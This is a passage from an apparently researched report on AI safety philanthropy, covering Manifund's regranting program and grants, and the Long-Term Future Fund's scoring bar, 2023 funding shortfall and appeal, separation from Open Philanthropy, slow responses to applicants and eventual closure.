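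While raising money for its 2026 program, Manifund compared its 2023 grant to an early investment in a company. The $143,000 would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of all its regranting to date. This is weak evidence because the $160 million is for future research, so it reflects one funder's confidence in Resolution and not yet any improvement in safety. Part of that confidence rests on the researchers from the AI Security Institute. If the return is proportional to the $160 million, counting only the $108 million base reduces it to about $5.1 million, just below the regranting budget.

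There is better evidence that the grant saved time. Hoogland said it was the group's first research funding and let them start months earlier. He was also fairly sure that the public endorsements helped them win money from SFF and others, but Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received the later funding anyway. The group's pending applications support Richardson's view, since it had already approached SFF before Manifund paid.

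Manifund contributed little to Timaeus's later funding. Timaeus asked for $670,000 on the site and received $80,680, according to its *Final update and close-out* (2026). The AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and SFF were among the funders that kept Timaeus going.

Becker's smaller grant to Robert Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, is stronger evidence that a regrantor changed what happened. Timaeus was already looking for money when Hubinger found it, but Long had not asked anyone for funding until Becker persuaded him to. Becker gave him $7,200, which paid for five weeks of work when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million.

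### Grants that suited the program less well

Richardson also discussed three grants that he thought were poor uses of regranting, though he said he had low confidence in these opinions. Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to the research organisation Epoch AI for a new test of AI models. The details were confidential, so the grant could not attract other funders as Timaeus's had, and Epoch already had large donors. Richardson also worried that such tests help companies make AI more capable.

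Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing platform, now called AI Frontiers, run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Manifund's rules allow regrantors to fund their own projects, but these grants receive closer scrutiny. Richardson objected that a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's organisation could do so directly, whereas regrantors are meant to use their knowledge of other people's work. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example because the platform had been running for only a couple of weeks.

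The third grant was $100,000 from Gleave to SaferAI, a French organisation working on AI risk management. Richardson feared that it was growing faster than its inexperienced leaders could handle. Gleave defended the grant by arguing that SaferAI was one of very few groups with influence on AI policy in the European Union and could not take Open Philanthropy's money. His second point is a good reason for a regrant, because the largest funder could not have stepped in.

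Chen added that these were not necessarily bad grants and that some of the recipients deserved much more money. He objected to a busy regrantor giving a large sum to an established organisation that had other funders. The three grants came to $550,000, nearly four times what Timaeus had received in 2023.

### Smaller grants, and more of them

For its 2025 program, Manifund encouraged regrantors to make grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to people unknown to larger funders. It looked for regrantors with time to spare, ideally at least five hours a month, and mostly avoided people who already made grants elsewhere.

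Manifund's public grant record, *Where regrantors give*, lists 146 grants for the cycle that ran from spring 2025 to June 2026, totalling $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. Only six exceeded $50,000, and many paid for things like a student's trip to a conference. But several regrantors often backed the same project, and the eight best-funded projects received more than half the money. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Lightcone Infrastructure, which had run Lightspeed, received $135,000 from four.

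Between 2023 and July 2026, the program paid out $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, according to the same record. That is about 3% of what Coefficient Giving committed to Resolution in a single grant.

Manifund hoped to raise between $2 million and $5 million for 2026. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 regrantors with good records and $50,000 each to 20 others, and add to some budgets later. It also began inviting people with at least $50,000 of their own to become regrantors. It was particularly interested in employees of AI companies, because many of its best regrantors had worked at one and some now had money to give away. These self-funded regrantors choose the grants, and Manifund handles the agreements and payments.

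## The Long-Term Future Fund: its funding bar, its shortfall and its appeal

The LTFF's managers had to work through every application they received, whereas Manifund's regrantors could look at whichever proposals interested them. Anyone could apply to the LTFF at any time for almost any project related to catastrophic risks. Bergal and colleagues reported that applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants (a 30% success rate), worth $9.1 million in total.

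### How the fund scored applications

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), by the fund managers Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, explains how the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications. One manager took the lead on each application, considered its likely benefits, harms and cost, and gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above its bar. Zero meant the grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score meant it would do harm. Managers took most care with scores near the bar, so the difference between a 3.5 and a 4 probably meant little.

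Zhang said in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session with Zhang, Parikh and seven colleagues, that the average usually came from two or three evaluators. Habryka, who was also an LTFF manager, said that one manager assessed the vast majority of applications and the chair then checked the result.

The Long-Term Future Fund's bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 after that. The first increase reflected the loss of money across the field. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the fund would have rejected 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022 if it had applied the 2.5 bar then. The fund raised the bar the second time because it was short of cash itself. On 3 July 2023 it had $992,870 in reserve, about a month's spending. Its published balance might have shown about $2 million, but the fund explained that this figure lagged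 behind its commitments.

The fund also put roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of the applications that had passed on hold, and did not tell everyone affected. One person who had applied at the end of April wrote publicly that they had emailed twice in four months without an answer. The fund apologised for missing the emails.

To show donors what their money would fund, Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and Zhang then combined details from real applications to create fictional ones for each level of funding.

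| Money for six months | Bar | Examples of grants the fund might add |
|---|---|---|
| $1M | above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety; $120,000 for a year of interpretability research by someone with a machine learning PhD |
| $5M | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher; $2,500 for two weeks' work on antitrust law and AI safety |
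| $7.5M | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to change research area after an earlier grant had produced little |

At 2.9, the fund could make all the grants in the first row but only some of those in the second. Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants six to twelve months of funding for a project that a mentor likes but the fund's managers do not. The median such application would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. The same person could therefore have been funded in October 2022 but rejected in January 2023.

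In November 2023 Parikh and Zhang published ten more fictional cases, this time based on applications the fund had narrowly rejected. One applicant wanted $7,000 for four months of research on how AI models learn social norms. Another wanted $10,000 for an immigration lawyer, because he needed a green card to take a US government job in AI policy. A software engineer with seven years' experience asked for $50,000 to spend six months moving into AI safety. The ten requests totaled $467,000, less than half of what the fund wanted to spend in a month. The fund regularly offered applicants less than they had asked for, but Parikh said a cut of 20% often made a grant unattractive to someone with other options.

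### Why MATS graduates were hit

The shortage coincided with the end of a MATS program. In its August appeal for donations, EA Funds (2023) quoted Habryka, who said that many MATS participants had applied for money to continue their research. He thought these applications were better than usual. They were also urgent, because graduates who could not get funding soon would have to find other work. He ranked the next $1.3 million of grants among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. The LTFF had itself given MATS $316,000 in June 2022, and it now struggled to fund the program's graduates.

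One participant in the question session asked why Open Philanthropy did not fund such promising projects itself. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF and also worked at Open Philanthropy, answered that Open Philanthropy had no open application process for this kind of technical work and only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. She estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. She thought it might fund some of the MATS graduates, but people without a contact there had no obvious way to ask for funding.

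### The separation from Open Philanthropy

In the summer of 2023, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy decided to cut several links between them. One was that Bergal worked for both. The chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund, another of the four EA Funds, also worked at Open Philanthropy. Claire Zabel supervised both chairs there, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly advised Parikh, who led EA Funds. Open Philanthropy had also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs over the previous year.

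EA Funds announced that both chairs would step down and that Parikh would report to a different board member. Open Philanthropy would stop making fixed grants to the two funds. For six months it would instead add $2 to every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million for each fund.

Parikh hoped the change would make small projects less dependent on one funder and more willing to disagree with it. Some of his fund managers had given Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than its own staff thought necessary. Zabel wanted other grantmakers to find good projects that Open Philanthropy might overlook. She said the match was meant to give outside donors' judgement more influence, so they should not read it as a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy also wanted to reduce the risk that either organisation would damage the other's reputation.

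Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022 according to EA Funds, and about 45% according to Bergal and colleagues. The LTFF wrote that the share was "historically" about 40%, which may be the 2022 figure used loosely. All three figures are consistent with Parikh's statement that most of the money came from elsewhere.

The LTFF paid out about $12 million in 2022, so Open Philanthropy's share was around $5 million, or $2.5 million per half-year. Through the match, Open Philanthropy was offering more than before, up to $3.5 million in six months, but the LTFF would receive all of it only if other donors gave $1.75 million first. Donations had been falling for a year, and Parikh admitted that he had spent little time on donors.

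With the match, each extra dollar from the public brought in two more from Open Philanthropy, whereas previously it might have led Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less. Zabel said that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grantmaking. A donor who thought those grants were just as good as the LTFF's therefore gained nothing from the match.

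Open Philanthropy excluded from its matching donors who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds or appeared to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel feared that matching their gifts would make the funds dependent on the existing major donors. The second limit presumably ruled out Tallinn.

### The August appeal

On 29 August 2023 Parikh and Zhang asked the public for money so that the LTFF could spend $1 million a month for six months and pay $200,000 towards EA Funds' operating costs.

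| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants and operating costs for six months | $6.2M |
| Donations already expected ($0.7M), tripled by the match | $2.1M |
| Shortfall | $4.1M |
| New donations that would still attract the match | $1.05M |
| Match on those donations | $2.1M |
| Further donations needed without a match | $0.95M |
| Total new donations needed | $2.0M |

The match was capped at $3.5 million. Expected donations would use up $1.4 million of that, leaving $2.1 million to match new ones. After that, each dollar donated would add only a dollar, so closing the gap would take more than the $1.37 million in new donations that would have been enough with an unlimited match.

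EA Funds had earlier estimated that the LTFF needed only $1.27 million in additional donations. It had divided a shortfall of $3.84 million by three and left out the cap. With the cap, the same figures give about $1.8 million. The operating costs and a slightly lower forecast of donations account for the rest of the difference.

The appeal gave unusually frank reasons not to donate. One was that EA Funds had less control over its grantees than an employer has over staff, and another was that small grants might keep talented people out of better jobs in technology, policy or universities. The appeal also listed the LTFF's slow responses and its lack of a technical expert in biosecurity. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, had just assessed a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the LTFF could afford.

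By 13 September the LTFF had raised $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. This allowed it to spend about $550,000 a month, a little over half its target. Zhang wrote that the fund was no longer very short of money but could still make good use of more. It could now afford everything in the $1 million tier and about half of the $5 million tier.

Donations then slowed. The matched total had reached only $1.28 million by mid-November, but donors filled the match by 21 December. With Open Philanthropy's share, the fund raised at least $5.25 million of the $6.2 million it wanted. Habryka had urged people to give in August because he expected larger donors to appear by December, after many of the urgent opportunities had gone. The timing of the donations suggests he was right, and some of the money probably came too late for the summer's MATS graduates.

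### What the fund paid for

In the following period, the fund accepted 19% of applications, about half the earlier rate, and paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, *May 2023 to March 2024*, 2024).

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 37% | 19% |
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
| Money paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
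| Average grant | $37,000 | $38,000 |

The average grant hardly changed, so the fund saved money mainly by supporting fewer people. Its funding bar peaked around September 2023 and had returned to roughly its early 2023 level by the time of the report. Zhang advised donors to treat November's near-misses as grants the fund would now narrowly accept. A few months' difference in timing might have decided the outcome for those applicants.

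Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical AI safety project. He and his co-authors published a test of whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also do so on hard ones, and found that they often do not. Logan Smith received $40,000 for six months' work on language-model tools for alignment research. His team later published a method for finding interpretable features in language models. Zhang thought work of this kind was among the year's most important advances in AI safety, but a senior researcher who read a draft of the report considered similar work by Anthropic much more valuable.

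Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $121,575 for a year, including $50,000 for contractors and other expenses. His videos typically drew between 100,000 and 200,000 views, but he had made none in the year before his latest one.

The fund's managers disagreed about a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people interested in AI safety. The lead evaluator strongly supported it and two others who examined it closely were not convinced, but it passed on a vote. Zhang and colleagues explained that the fund tended to approve a project when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral. This gave unusual applicants some of the advantage they had under the S-Process, although strong opposition could still pull the average below the bar.

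### Slow answers and part-time staff

Applicants complained most about slow responses. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Bergal gave a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants had waited a very long time. She apologised to the people affected and accepted a fair share of the blame.

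Bergal had replaced the fund's three application rounds a year with rolling applications. She still thought this had brought in good projects that other funders would have missed, but it also gave managers a constant stream of separate deadlines. Most of them worked on the fund for between three and ten hours a week, outside their main jobs, and Parikh was EA Funds' only full-time employee. After FTX collapsed, the fund received more applications and each decision was harder. Bergal had to assign applications, track deadlines and check other managers' decisions, so work was delayed waiting for her. Managers also discussed grants less, and she said the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

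Habryka put the LTFF's total staff time at about one and a half full-time jobs. With around 1,000 applications a year, that left roughly three hours for each, even if managers did nothing else. This limited time helps explain why the fund generally gave rejected applicants no feedback.

In the September session, Ryan Carey pointed out that the fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks. He understood that applicants sometimes had to send several emails after that deadline and wait weeks more. He thought that if the LTFF could not manage the basics, donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere.

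Zhang called this very fair, but Parikh disagreed. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and SFF, and noted that the LTFF had assessed more than 1,000 applications in sixteen months with mostly part-time staff. Another participant, who had raised money for traditional nonprofits, said that foundations usually took three to six months. A wait that long is harder for someone with no salary than for an organisation with reserves.

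Habryka blamed a roughly fivefold increase in the fund's work over the past one to two years. According to the fund's figures, applications rose less than that over the same period, from 35 a month to 90. Another commenter replied that a fund should be able to adapt its systems to an increase that had lasted between eight months and two years. Zhang said the fund already sent automatic deadline reminders, but that managers who had missed one deadline found it easier to miss the next.

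The LTFF struggled to hire more managers. Joel Becker, the Manifund regrantor, asked why, given that Manifund and the FTX Future Fund had recruited people easily. Bergal answered that regrantors could make the grants that excited them in their own time, while LTFF managers had to commit to regular hours on incoming applications. She had also found that weaker evaluators added to her work, because she could not trust their summaries and had to read the applications herself.

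Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, thought the fund should hire people with more time even if they had less expertise. She said busy managers relied on their personal networks, which made the fund much more likely to support applicants they already knew. Most applicants already came from the same circles. By Parikh's rough count, 50% to 60% of about 200 recent applicants had heard of the LTFF through the EA community.

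The most serious complaint came from the founder of AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. The founder wrote, in a comment on the separation from Open Philanthropy, that their experience with EA Funds was "a significant part of my decision to shut down AI Safety Support." Parikh apologised and asked for details in private. The founder gave none in public, so it is unclear whether the complaint was about delays, a rejection or something else.

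Zhang began working nearly full-time for EA Funds in 2023, and Parikh took over as chair. The fund's reputation was slow to recover. When the EA Infrastructure Fund appealed for money in 2025, a commenter wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund had historically been "pretty bad to applicants". The Infrastructure Fund replied that it received fewer applications and was less stretched.

### Closure and the Transformative AI Fund

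In December 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund still argued that the field needed it. Many other funders took applications only at certain times, wanted a long track record or avoided controversial work, and the fund said it should continue until someone else filled these gaps.

By 2026 Parikh thought that others largely had. In EA Funds' announcement of the closure, he wrote that several funders now made many grants for technical research, career changes and policy work. Employees of AI companies were also preparing to give away billions of dollars. To use that money well, he thought, the field needed people who could notice neglected problems and act on them more than it needed extra hours spent assessing applications. He doubted that full-time grantmaking developed this ability. He and the other managers believed they could do more good in other jobs, some of which still involved grants.

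Parikh also had a legal reason. EA Funds is now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the grants that most excited him were often the riskiest for the Centre. These included grants to individuals and companies, and grants for work close to political advocacy. He had begun to limit which grants he considered in order to fit the Centre's procedures. He thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

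The managers kept up to three-quarters of the remaining balance to direct themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The rest went to a new Transformative AI Fund under Lowe Lundin. The LTFF planned to give roughly $2 million through the Commons. If that was its full three-quarters, the new fund started with about $670,000. With applicants' permission, the LTFF transferred almost all its open applications to the Commons.

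EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs visitors to Lundin's fund, which accepts applications at any time and makes small grants to individuals and new organisations. The fund focuses on powerful AI, whereas the LTFF could support any work on the long-term future. Parikh planned to advise it but did not want it to use the LTFF's name, because he thought the LTFF's record belonged to the people who had made its decisions. The new fund is still part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which is working on simpler procedures for the unusual grants that Parikh had found difficult to make.
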